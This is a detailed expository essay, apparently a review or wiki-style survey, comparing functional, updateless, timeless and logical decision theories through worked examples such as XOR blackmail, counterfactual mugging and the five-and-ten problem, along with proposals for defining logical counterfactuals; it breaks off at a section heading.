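Yudkowsky and Soares also mention functional decision theorists who hope to avoid the "do" operator. Their agent would condition on the logical fact that her function returns a, and choose the a with the highest expected value. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares call this "an evidential version of FDT". They don't adopt it, because nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false logical sentence.

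Wei Dai favours conditioning of this kind. In *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 LessWrong thread, Soares says that he tried to make the paper's formalization general enough to include it, although the emphasis was elsewhere. The formalization may include it because, in Pearl's framework, setting a variable that has no arrows leading into it has the same effect as conditioning on it. In the FDT graph for Newcomb's problem, the output of the agent's function is such a variable. Setting the output and conditioning on it therefore give each option the same value, provided that the agent assigns each output a nonzero probability beforehand.

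Evidential FDT differs from EDT. In the "cosmic ray problem", an agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent who believes that she almost always takes the $1 will take it again, because taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit her. An evidential FDT agent conditions on the output of her function instead. She takes the $100, because a ray would change her action but not that output.

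The two versions of FDT also agree about XOR blackmail, another case from Soares and Fallenstein. An honest predictor finds out whether an agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because given the letter, paying means that there are no termites.

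Let p be the probability of termites before the letter arrives, and suppose the predictor is never wrong. An FDT agent whose output for "letter" is "pay" gets the letter only if the house has no termites, so her expected loss is $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p). If her output is "refuse", she gets the letter only if there are termites, and her expected loss is $1,000,000p. She refuses. Conditioning on the output gives the same result as setting it, because p is the same either way. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges her the $1,000 even when there are termites, although a payer would then get no letter. It reaches the same verdict.)

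The two versions give different advice only if the output is correlated with something that doesn't depend on it, such as another mathematical fact. Imagine that a stranger will give an agent $1,000,000 if a certain enormous number is prime. The agent can also take or leave another $1,000, and nobody is predicting her choice. But she suspects that her deliberation uses this number somewhere. She thinks the number is 60% likely to be prime given that her function returns "leave", and 40% likely given that it returns "take".

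If she conditions on her output, leaving the money is worth $600,000 and taking it is worth $401,000, so she leaves it. If she sets her output in a graph with no arrow from the output to the number, the number's chance of being prime doesn't change, and she takes the $1,000. A defender of conditioning can reply that a careful reasoner wouldn't have such beliefs. That may be true, but showing it would require an account of how careful reasoners assign probabilities to unproved mathematics, and neither founding paper gives one.

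The versions also differ when the agent is certain what she will do. She can still set her output to an act that she gives a probability of zero, but she can't condition on that act in the ordinary way. The missing definition matters because the evidential version needs some way to handle this case.

### What a full specification would need

*Cheating Death in Damascus* says that a full specification of FDT requires a theory of similarity between algorithms as well as a theory of logical counterfactuals. Similarity matters because a predictor seldom runs an exact copy of the agent, and what a decent approximation does should still vary to some extent with what she does. The paper concludes that FDT "will remain underspecified in important respects" without either an account of reasoning about contradictions or a reformulation that avoids them.

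The principle that all copies of a function return the same output, even in counterfactual scenarios, is enough to handle a game against an exact twin. But Levinstein and Soares need more than this principle for two of the cases in their paper.

In the first case, the philosopher Andy Egan's "Psychopath Button", an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares say it is "less clear" how to model this case for FDT than for CDT, and that there are several ways to do it.

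They prefer to treat psychopathy as a matter of how someone would act in various circumstances. The agent's decision function determines how she would act, so if it returned "press", she would be a psychopath and would die. She therefore doesn't press the button. This holds even if everyone is born either a psychopath or not, because whether she is one still depends on her function, though not causally.

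An endnote mentions another reading, in which psychopathy bypasses a person's reasoning and partly controls her actions directly. On this reading, the output of her function makes no difference to whether she is a psychopath. Suppose she values a world without psychopaths at $1,000 and her life at $1,000,000. Suppose also that her reasoning is equally likely to be in control whether or not she is a psychopath. If r is her probability of being one, pressing gains her $1,000(1 − r) and costs her $1,000,000r. She therefore presses if r is below about 0.1%, whereas on the first reading she wouldn't press however small r was.

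The second case is James Joyce's "Murder Lesion". An agent has a gun aimed at a despot and wants only what is best for her country. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit.

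Levinstein and Soares reject drawing an arrow from the lesion to the output of the agent's function, because the lesion can't change what a fixed function returns. It must affect her act in some other way, which the story leaves unspecified. In the version they work out, a hard-wired tendency to shoot or to abstain takes over with probability y, and otherwise she does what FDT recommends. The lesion affects which tendency she has, but not how likely it is to take over.

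FDT's recommendation matters only when no tendency takes over. In that case, the chance that she has the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Returning "shoot" therefore adds 2(1 − y) to her expected utility, and FDT recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares say that filling in the story differently can produce different problems with different correct answers.

In both cases, a defender can reasonably say that the story leaves out too much detail. No decision theory can give good advice about a lesion without a description of what the lesion does, and FDT requires a fuller description than CDT does. This defence doesn't work as well for similarity between algorithms. One could know every detail of how the agent and the predictor think and still not know how far the prediction would change if the agent's function returned something else.

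### Acts and policies again

In the policy-selecting version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to equation (4), the agent intervenes on a single node, FDT(−), which represents her whole function rather than its output for one observation. They don't write out the equation. Adapting equation (4) gives:

best policy = argmax over π of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, −) = π))

Here π stands for a policy. The agent finds the best policy and then does what it prescribes for her observation. With ten possible observations and two acts, she has 1,024 policies to compare, so the preferred version can take much more work.

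They qualify their claim that the difference matters only in multi-agent dilemmas with "so far as we can tell". *Cheating Death in Damascus* mentions "a few more important differences" between its equation and its authors' favoured version, but leaves the details to another work. A commenter in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* called the 2017 formulation "a downgrade" from updateless decision theory because it selects acts, and said the footnote was wrong.

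In replies quoted in the thread, Soares first said that he knew of no case that required policy selection but didn't involve coordination between several agents. He also thought that people had credited policy selection with results that come from not updating on one's observations. His example was blackmail, where an agent using equation (4) already refuses while choosing one output at a time.

### A room of the other colour

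The thread has two examples where this isn't enough. In one, a person wakes up in a room that is either red or blue and must press button A or button B. A predictor works out which button she would press if the room were the other colour. If she would press a different button there, she gets $100. The game is like Wei Dai's button game, except that a prediction replaces the second player.

Suppose the room is red and the agent uses equation (4). Let s be her probability that she would press A in a blue room. Pressing A is worth $100(1 − s) and pressing B is worth $100s. If s is one half, the buttons tie, as they did in Wei Dai's game. An agent who breaks ties alphabetically then presses A in either room and gets nothing.

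Other values of s don't help if she has the same expectations about both colours. If in each room she thinks she is 60% likely to press A in the other, she will press B in both and again get nothing. To win with equation (4), she has to start with different expectations about red and blue, such as that she tends to press A in red rooms and B in blue ones.

With policy selection, she doesn't need any such expectation. As in the button game, two policies win, and she can break the tie however she likes, because she breaks it before taking the colour of her room into account. So she would choose the same policy in either room, and she gets the $100.

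The same reply includes a version with no predictor. A person with amnesia wakes up on two consecutive days in rooms of different colours, and gets $100 if she presses different buttons on the two days. Choosing one act at a time can fail in the same way here, even though she is playing alone.

### Two outputs that have to match

In the other example, an agent will learn the value of O, a logical variable that she initially considers equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then take action 0 or action 1. A predictor knows the agent's source code but not the value of O. The predictor works out p0, the probability that she takes action 1 if O is 0, and p1, the probability that she takes action 1 if O is 1. The agent's utility is p0 − 100(p0 − p1)², so it depends only on these predictions.

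The first term gives her a small reward for taking action 1 when O is 0. The second gives her a large penalty if she would act differently in the two cases. If she always takes one definite action in each case, there are four policies:

| Action if O = 0 | Action if O = 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −100 |
| 1 | 0 | −99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Policy selection picks the last row. But suppose the agent uses equation (4) and expects to take action 0 in both cases. Switching to action 1 would take her from 0 to −99 if she learns that O is 0, and from 0 to −100 if she learns that O is 1. She has no reason to change either output alone, so she gets 0 when she could have had 1.

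She can do much worse than that. When O is 0, equation (4) recommends action 1 if she thinks there is more than a 49.5% chance that she would take action 1 in the other case. When O is 1, the threshold is 50%. If she puts both chances at 49.7%, she takes action 1 in the first case and action 0 in the second, and ends up with −99. If she puts both above 50%, she gets the best result. Her payoff therefore depends on what she happens to expect of herself, even though the equation and the graph are the same.

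She gets stuck only because she has to choose either 0 or 1. If she could randomize, she could start from 0 in both cases and raise p0 to 0.005, gaining 0.0025. Raising p1 to match would gain her another 0.0025, and she could reach the best policy by repeating these steps. The example confirms the commenter's modest claim that graph intervention "isn't guaranteed" to solve the problem.

### Soares's answer

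Soares replied that he hadn't thought of framing these problems in terms of predictors, and he agreed that it was wrong to say policy selection matters only in multi-agent dilemmas. He proposed the weaker claim that it matters only in problems that one can *transform* into multi-agent ones, where the instances of an agent have to coordinate before they make their observations. The note "EDIT: retracted" appears at this reply in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*. It isn't clear whether the note covers the concession, the weaker claim, or both, but the examples work whatever he withdrew.

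The weaker claim would be hard to refute, because it comes close to defining a multi-agent problem as one that needs policy selection. By this standard, one person with amnesia counts as several agents. But Soares also had a more useful test in mind, which is whether each instance of the agent can work out what to do by itself once it has seen its observation. It can in the transparent Newcomb problem, because leaving the $1,000 when box B is full is best whatever the agent would do if the box were empty, but it can't in the coloured rooms, because the best button to press in a red room depends on which one the agent would press in a blue room.

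FDT-action and FDT-policy are therefore two versions of FDT that can give different advice to agents with the same beliefs and the same graph. Yudkowsky and Soares could remove this ambiguity by saying which equation they prefer, and their advice in the dilemmas they discuss would stay the same. The missing account of dependence is harder to fix because both versions take the graph G as an input, so switching from actions to policies wouldn't settle a disagreement about what the predictor would have done.

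## How the names have been used: updateless, functional and logical decision theory

The split between FDT-action and FDT-policy looks like a flaw if Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to be a single theory, but harmless if they meant the name for a family. Some people close to the 2017 paper have said in comment threads that it was meant for a family, but the published descriptions suggest a single theory. In their abstract, Yudkowsky and Soares present "a new decision theory", and the version of the abstract in *New paper*, MIRI's announcement, describes FDT agents as following "one simple and coherent decision rule".

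### A name for the whole family

The clearest statements come from Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs at MIRI. He wrote in a LessWrong comment that people had used "UDT" for several different approaches, and that FDT was a new name for the "central cluster of UDT-ish theories", from which he excluded TDT. The comment was online by March 2019, when riceissa quoted from it. In the 2018 thread *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, Bensinger wrote that FDT "was originally meant to refer to the superset/family of UDT-ish views".

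Bensinger wanted a new name partly because "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on. It had also become ambiguous, because people kept adding modifiers to it to name very different things. "UDT 1.1", Wei Dai's name for his policy-selecting version, was more precise but a little awkward to say. UDT also included some extra philosophy. Bensinger had heard someone describe it as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, the study of how an observer should reason about her own place in the world. The anthropic part says roughly that only decisions, and probabilities multiplied by utilities, matter, and that it makes no sense to ask what an agent should expect to experience. Bensinger wanted a name for the decision theory alone, so that people could evaluate the two parts separately.

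Bensinger's two descriptions don't quite match, because a central cluster leaves out the outliers and a superset includes them. But his point about anthropics explains why FDT might be the larger class. FDT commits people to less than UDT does, so there can be more versions of it. Anyone who accepts all of UDT also accepts FDT, and someone who rejects UDT's anthropics can still accept FDT.

Bensinger also noticed that by 2018 some readers had started to use "FDT" for only the more CDT-like variants of UDT, so the name already had both a wide and a narrow meaning. The paper explains the idea in CDT-like terms, which he attributed to ease of exposition. He found the narrower usage confusing, though he wondered whether it meant that researchers needed narrow names more than they needed a name for the family.

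### Wei Dai and the missing name

Soares, who unlike Bensinger is an author of the paper, gave a different reason for not calling the theory UDT. Bensinger copied his explanation into the 2018 thread from an email. Dai didn't endorse the paper's focus on causal-style graphs, Soares wrote, and as far as he could remember this was also a reason why Dai declined to be a co-author. He added that he didn't want to put words in Dai's mouth. (The paper does list Dai's 2009 proposal, along with the work of five other people, as a source of similar ideas.)

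In a comment on riceissa's post, Dai wrote that he had originally specified UDT in terms of conditioning on a logical fact about a program's output, and that he still preferred this, partly because it seemed simpler. If he had put his name on a paper about a causal-style theory, he explained, people would have wondered what had changed his mind. But he endorsed other people's work on "causal-style FDT" as an alternative to "evidential-style UDT".

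This fits the narrow meaning better than the wide one. Soares and Dai both say the paper favours one way of reasoning about counterpossibles, and Dai prefers another. But Soares also tried to make the formalization general enough to include Dai's approach, which suggests he didn't want the name to exclude it. Whether Dai rejects FDT therefore depends on which meaning is used. He doesn't accept the graph-based approach that the paper emphasizes, but his own theory is one of the original members of Bensinger's family of theories.

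### Whether the family includes TDT

Other researchers at MIRI have drawn the boundary of the family differently. *MIRI/Open Philanthropy exchange on decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between some of them and Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Carlsmith asked for a case where FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts, and Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion. Both were treating FDT as a specific theory. Abram Demski replied that FDT was "supposed to be an overarching framework", while updateless EDT was a specific theory. He said that FDT might or might not be updateless, and that "Updateful FDT is basically TDT."

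In his glossary at the top of the same post, Bensinger calls FDT "an umbrella term" for UDT-like approaches, but he describes TDT as an older theory that FDT and UDT replaced. Demski, by contrast, treats TDT as a version of FDT.

The difference matters in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows that the coin has landed tails.

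A TDT agent updates on the coin having landed tails. The $10,000 is no longer available and paying would lose her $100, so she refuses. An agent who uses equation (4) chooses her output for the input "tails" and still counts the scenario where the coin lands heads. She pays, because paying is then worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, which is $4,950. If TDT counts as a version of FDT, "FDT agents pay" is true of some versions and false of others, although equation (4) itself implies that the agent pays.

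### Logical decision theory on Arbital

The label "logical decision theory" (LDT) is broader still. Its main source is Arbital, an online reference site whose pages on LDT LessWrong later imported. Arbital's top page on the subject, *Logical decision theories*, describes LDTs as algorithms that embody "some variant of" the rule that one should decide as though determining the logical output of one's algorithm. It says the 2017 paper is about the "functional decision theory" variant of LDT. LessWrong's *Guide to Logical Decision Theory*, also imported from Arbital, describes LDT as a family "of varying levels of formalization".

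LessWrong readers disagree about how FDT relates to LDT. Some think FDT is the kind of LDT that fully specifies its logical counterfactuals. Others think LDT is the fully specified theory and FDT is an incomplete variant, in which the thought experiment has to state what would follow from a different output.

The longer Arbital pages don't support either reading. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* calls FDT the "most general form" of LDT and presents it as a formula for choosing a policy. In this formula, the probability of each outcome is conditional on the logical fact that the agent's algorithm outputs the policy being evaluated. The page calls the formula "formally incomplete" because nobody has fully specified how to calculate these probabilities.

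According to the same introduction, the only complete LDTs are ones that calculate special cases. Proof-based decision theory adds "my algorithm outputs this policy" as a premise in a formal logical system and derives what follows. TDT starts from a causal graph in which some nodes represent logical propositions, and applies Pearl's "do" operation to the node for the agent's algorithm.

On Arbital, LDT is a class of theories and FDT is the general formula, which gives a complete theory only when someone adds a way of calculating the conditional. Yudkowsky likewise describes LDTs as "really a family" in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft page that he edited with others, and says that none is clearly ahead of the rest in all respects. He argues that the FDT formula still gives a clear result for anyone who finds it obvious how the universe would have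 looked if their algorithm had returned something else.

The formula on Arbital differs from equation (4), the 2017 paper's formula for FDT, in that it selects policies rather than acts and contains no graph. Equation (4) has more in common with what Arbital calls timeless decision theory (TDT), since both use the "do" operation on a graph with logical nodes.

The two accounts also differ over how well an agent knows herself. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is a variant of the smoking lesion in which a parasite makes people fonder of cats and the agent must decide whether to pet one. He assumes that an FDT agent knows her own algorithm. If infected agents have slightly different utility functions, she should already have worked out from her own utility function how likely she is to be infected. In the 2017 paper's model of the smoking lesion, the agent isn't sure which of two functions she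 is computing. The difference is easy to miss because FDT recommends going ahead in both cases, petting the cat in one and smoking in the other.

### A table and its limits

riceissa's comparison in 2019 was an attempt to sort this out. It covers nine theories and classifies them by what the agent chooses between, whether she is updateless, and what kind of counterfactual she uses. Seven of the nine use logical counterfactuals:

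| Theory | Chooses between | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
| UDT1 | acts | yes |
| FDT-action | acts | yes |
| UDT1.1 | policies | yes |
| FDT-policy | policies | yes |
| UDT2 | algorithms | yes |
| TDT | acts | no |
| LDT | unspecified | unspecified |

The entry for LDT is what one would expect for the name of a class. FDT, however, has two rows, each identical to a row for a version of UDT. riceissa thought that FDT-action and UDT1, Dai's original proposal, always give the same decisions, and asked readers for a counterexample. The only differences riceissa saw were in notation, emphasis and some further assumptions in UDT.

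If UDT1 conditions on its output, as Dai says it does, there is a counterexample. Conditioning on the output and setting it lead to different choices in the case of the enormous number that may be prime. The table can't show this difference because it puts both methods under "logical".

In his reply, Demski suggested a better classification with two dimensions, one from causal to evidential and the other from non-logical to logical. Equation (4) is then causal and logical, Dai's UDT is evidential and logical, and CDT and EDT are their non-logical counterparts.

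But he also warned against taking any such classification too seriously, because the categories are "clusters rather than fully formalized options". One can write a decision problem as a game tree, a causal network, a program or a logical theory, and a new formalism may reveal distinctions that an old one blurred. Calling FDT a cluster goes further than calling it a family, as Bensinger did, because a cluster has no definite edge and may gain a member whenever someone invents a new formalism, whereas someone could in principle list all the members of a family.

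Much work remains even after someone has picked a row, as FDT-policy shows. Yudkowsky and Soares never wrote out its equation, so riceissa put one together from their notation and a device on an Arbital page. This equation includes the agent's observation in the supposition about which policy she uses. When a reader questioned the notation more than six years later, riceissa said the observation probably didn't belong there, because a policy already covers every observation.

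### How people use the names now

Recent writers still use the names differently. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* attacks FDT as one theory, "the Rationalist decision theory du jour". A defender's reply on LessWrong says that a significant number of leading philosophers accept "some flavor of FDT", which implies that FDT has more than one version. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note on a language model's opinions about decision theory, lists FDT and UDT as two examples of "LessWrong-style theories". Alex Flint also treated UDT as a separate theory when he asked how to add it to his Python program, though by riceissa's table the program may already have contained UDT, because it had no observations.

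A critic can avoid the problem by specifying which text they are criticizing. William MacAskill does this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which mentions FDT "and its variants" but concentrates on the 2017 paper so that there is "a clear object of discussion". His objections may not apply to a defender's different version of FDT, but both he and the defender can tell when they don't.

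### Cooperating with a rock

People use "FDT" for a whole family of theories, for the graph-based approach of the 2017 paper, and for equation (4) alone. Soares moves between these meanings in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He makes claims about what agents following "logical decision theory (FDT/UDT/etc.)" do, then advises readers who can't yet derive such claims to work through the 2017 paper until equation (4) makes sense.

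Soares discusses a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. Normally an LDT agent defects, since the rock will cooperate whatever she does. But suppose that only 10% of her possible opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate if and only if she would cooperate both with them and with a rock. Soares says that LDT agents would then cooperate with the rock.

He gives no payoffs, but those in Arbital's introduction for computer scientists will do. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent can tell a rock from the other opponents, so she has four policies:

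| Against a rock | Against the others | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 2 |
| cooperate | defect | 1.1 |
| defect | cooperate | 0.3 |
| defect | defect | 1.2 |

Under the policy-selecting version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent picks the first row, so she cooperates with the rock and Soares's claim is true.

Under equation (4), what she does depends on what she expects of herself. Suppose she expects to defect against everyone. When she meets a rock, she compares the last row with the second and defects, because 1.2 is more than 1.1. When she meets one of the others, she compares the last row with the third and defects again. She cooperates with the rock only if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 18 chance that she would cooperate with the others. If she thinks the chance is lower, she can follow the equation perfectly and average 1.2 when she could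 have averaged 2.

A TDT agent defects against the rock whatever she expects herself to do. Once she has seen that her opponent is a rock, she ignores the other 90% and defects because that gets her 3 instead of 2. Arbital counts TDT as a logical decision theory and Demski counts it as a version of FDT, so on either classification Soares's claim is false of at least one member of the family.

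## Attempts to define logical counterfactuals, and where they disagree

TDT, UDT and FDT differ over what an agent chooses between and whether she updates on what she sees. People who agree on both points can still disagree about what she should imagine when she supposes that her function returns a given output. Researchers have tried to make this supposition precise in several ways. These proposals can give different advice, so it matters which one FDT means, and whether FDT is one theory or many is more than a question about words. The main proposals agree about Newcomb's problem but can disagree about two test puzzles, one about choosing between $5 and $10 and one about a bridge with a troll under it.

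### Searching for proofs

In proof-based decision theory, the agent asks what it can prove from the premise that it returns a. The agent is a program, A, which has its own source code. Its situation is a second program, U, which returns a payoff and may run A along the way. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express claims about programs because one can encode programs as numbers. For each action a, the agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns a, then U returns u". It then takes the action with the highest payoff that it can prove. (Some researchers call this modal decision theory, because modal logic can treat "it is provable that" as an operator.)

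In one version of Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor works by running A. The program U runs A twice, once to decide whether to fill box B and once to see what the agent does. Both runs return the same answer, so PA proves that U returns $1,000,000 if A returns "one box" and $1,000 if A returns "two boxes". The agent therefore takes one box. The prediction's dependence on the agent's function follows from A occurring twice in U, so nobody has to draw an arrow between them. But this works only if the agent has its whole situation written as a program.

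The difficulty is that in ordinary logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. So if the agent doesn't take an action, every claim about what follows from taking it is true, however absurd. This causes problems only when the agent proves one of these claims and acts on it.

That happens in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and nobody is predicting its choice. A simple version of A looks for a proof of the sentence S, "if A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets nothing". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't.

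One would expect no such proof to exist, because anyone who takes the $10 gets $10. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", PA also proves S. This is enough to produce the proof:

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true too, because its "if" clause is false.
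4. So if S is provable, S is true. PA can prove this by reading the agent's code, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. PA hasn't proved anything false, since the agent never takes the $10. An agent that stops at the first comparison it can prove runs the same risk, depending on the order it checks proofs in.

The simple agent favours $5 by mistake, not because it follows a different version of FDT. It goes wrong because "A takes the $10, therefore it gets nothing" doesn't express the supposition that FDT requires. Setting the agent's output to "$10" in any sensible graph gives it $10, and the problem contains no predictor, twin or lesion that would make decision theories give different answers.

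One repair is the "chicken rule". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action immediately. Suppose again that PA proves S. PA can also prove from U's code that taking the $10 pays $10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule then makes the agent take the $10, and S is false. Step 4 no longer works, and PA doesn't prove S unless PA is unsound.

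An agent that chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove already has something like this rule built in. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take an action, PA would also prove that the action leads to the best possible payoff, and the agent would take it. Such an agent takes the $10.

### Conditioning on a fact about source code

In Wei Dai's approach, the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and conditions on the claim that its source code, X, outputs a policy π. It looks for the π with the highest value of E(U | "X outputs π"). In Newcomb's problem, this gives each option the same value as equation (4) does.

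A reader of riceissa's comparison asked Dai why a problem as simple as Newcomb's requires uncertainty about logic. Dai replied that it is needed to define what "I make this decision" means. One could treat "I" as a basic notion, but he thinks this leads to all kinds of problems, so he replaces the statement with a claim about what a piece of source code outputs. That claim is mathematical, so an agent can condition on it only if the agent is uncertain about some mathematics. Dai prefers this approach because it is simple and because he knows of no compelling argument for reasoning with graphs. He grants that the conditioning approach has unresolved problems, but he isn't convinced that graphs would solve them.

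Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, since it gives every provable statement a probability of 1. Logical induction, which researchers at MIRI introduced in 2016, does allow it. It works like a market where traders buy and sell bets on mathematical sentences, and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Once a sentence is proved, traders can profit without risk by buying bets on it for less than 1, so the price has to approach 1. Until then, the price can be between 0 and 1. For a decimal digit of pi that nobody has calculated, a sensible price for "this digit is 7" is about 10%.

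An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can't use this rule in the five-and-ten problem, because conditioning on "X outputs $10" would mean dividing by zero. An agent that is only nearly certain can do the calculation, but the result may be badly wrong. It might believe that it would take the $10 only if something had gone wrong, and that it would then get nothing. It never discovers this mistake because it takes the $5 every time.

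Under the probabilistic chicken rule, the agent takes any action to which it assigns probability zero. A stricter version has it take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold. A closely related remedy is to act at random occasionally. After an agent has taken the $10 a few times by chance and received $10, it no longer expects to get nothing from that choice. As with the proof search, an agent that keeps taking the $5 has poor beliefs about its own output and isn't following a different version of FDT.

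Conditioning also has a practical limitation. Dai points out in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that UDT assumes an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so whether another program's output correlates with the agent's own is a well-defined mathematical question. People don't have their source code, and Dai lists how they should reason about such correlations as an unsolved problem.

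### Setting a node in a graph

In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein thought that graph surgery, which cuts the arrows into an agent's action, might be a convenient way to make practical decisions, but they weren't sure it would let CDT identify the best one. The 2017 paper kept the surgery but applied it to the output of the decision function instead of the action.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, do this more systematically. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has a second variable attached to it, its mechanism, which sets how the first one depends on the things that influence it. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from D̃ to D and another from D̃ to the mechanism of the prediction. A CDT agent sets D, while an FDT agent sets D̃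 and compares the values of

E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

where d̃ is a possible rule. As in equation (4), she doesn't condition on her observations.

The result depends on what it means to change D̃. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program compiled from the same source code. If changing the agent's rule means changing the physical result of compiling the agent's own copy, the twin's rule stays the same, and the shared source code is a common cause of two separate rules. If it means changing how that code compiles everywhere, the twin's rule changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph that uses the second meaning "logical-causal". They define FDT as CDT in which the agent picks a rule without updating and uses a logical-causal graph.

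Making one alteration without the other, or replacing the intervention with conditioning, produces these neighbours of FDT:

| Rule | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

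Updateless CDT doesn't work as a reading of FDT, because its agent defects against an exact copy of itself. Updateful FDT two-boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, whereas equation (4) leads to one-boxing, so it belongs in the family only if the name "FDT" is used broadly enough to include TDT. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no updateful variant of FDT in the literature, although Demski had said two years earlier that updateful FDT was basically TDT.

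Updateless EDT is harder to tell apart from FDT. The two seem to differ only in problems like the smoking lesion, which many philosophers suspect of being badly defined, and MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They don't equate it with Dai's UDT, however. UDT appears to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion, so they prefer to class UDT as logical-causal, although Dai describes it as evidential. They add that UDT and FDT are hard to compare because neither has a formal definition.

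An agent that sets a node solves the five-and-ten problem without a chicken rule or experiments. Its model has to include a payoff for each output, even one the agent is certain not to give, so the agent supposes that it outputs "$10", reads off a payoff of $10, and takes the $10.

But somebody has to supply the model, and MacDermott and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody can yet explain how to find it. Updateless EDT avoids this problem because it needs only records of what agents did and what payoffs they received.

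### Taking the counterfactuals as given

At a 2025 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, Vanessa Kosoy presented a formalism in which FDT takes its counterfactuals as given. The formalism specifies a set of possible outcomes, a loss for each outcome, a set of policies, and which outcomes are consistent with the agent following each policy. FDT also receives a mapping K that assigns each policy π a probability distribution K(π) over the outcomes consistent with π. The agent chooses the policy π with the smallest expected loss under K(π).

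The formalism gives an exact test for when a problem goes beyond ordinary causation. Kosoy calls a problem "formally causal" if any two distributions, K(π) and K(π′), assign the same probability to every outcome consistent with both policies. Newcomb's problem passes this test trivially, since no outcome is consistent with both one-boxing and two-boxing. The transparent version fails it. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent always takes both boxes when box B is empty. The outcome "box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes" is then consistent with either policy for a full box, but its probability is 0 if she would leave the $1,000 when the box is full and 1 if she would take it.

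The formalism doesn't specify where K comes from. A proof search, a logically uncertain distribution or a graph could each supply K, so it has the same role here as the graph in equation (4). Kosoy uses FDT as her "gold standard" for comparing other theories, but says that it is unclear how to give its counterfactuals a strict meaning and that in a deeper sense FDT is ill-defined.

One way to produce such a mapping is to have the agent forget things about itself. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, argues that an agent's suppositions become impossible because it knows, or could work out, too much about how it decides. To consider an output that its function f doesn't return, the agent should imagine a similar function, f′, that does return it, and put f′ wherever f occurs. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT′. Every scenario the agent considers is then consistent.

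In the five-and-ten problem, the $10 is the only option that an agent can consistently imagine taking if it knows it maximizes its payoff, so it has no alternative to compare. The agent should forget that it maximizes its payoff and remember only that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its average payoff is then 5p + 10(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0, so the agent again takes the $10 without a chicken rule.

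An agent that forgets too much can't evaluate its options. Chris_Leong illustrates this by adding a second stage to the transparent Newcomb problem. After taking one box, the agent chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, and after taking both, it chooses between nothing and $10 million. If it has forgotten that it prefers more money, it can't tell what either first move is worth. His solution is for the agent to choose a single policy for all the stages, which leads it to take both boxes and then the $10 million. He describes the scheme as informal and hasn't yet said in what respects f′ must resemble f. Two people who erase different facts can also end up with different mappings.

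He also makes dependence relative to what an agent knows. Suppose two people each choose A or B, and a predictor knows that each would choose A after hearing either "the other will choose A" or "the other will choose the same as you". If the first person hears the first message and the second person hears the second, the first regards the other's choice as fixed, while the second thinks both choices vary together. On this account, a graph of subjunctive dependence describes an agent's information, so two agents in the same situation can correctly draw different graphs.

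### The bridge

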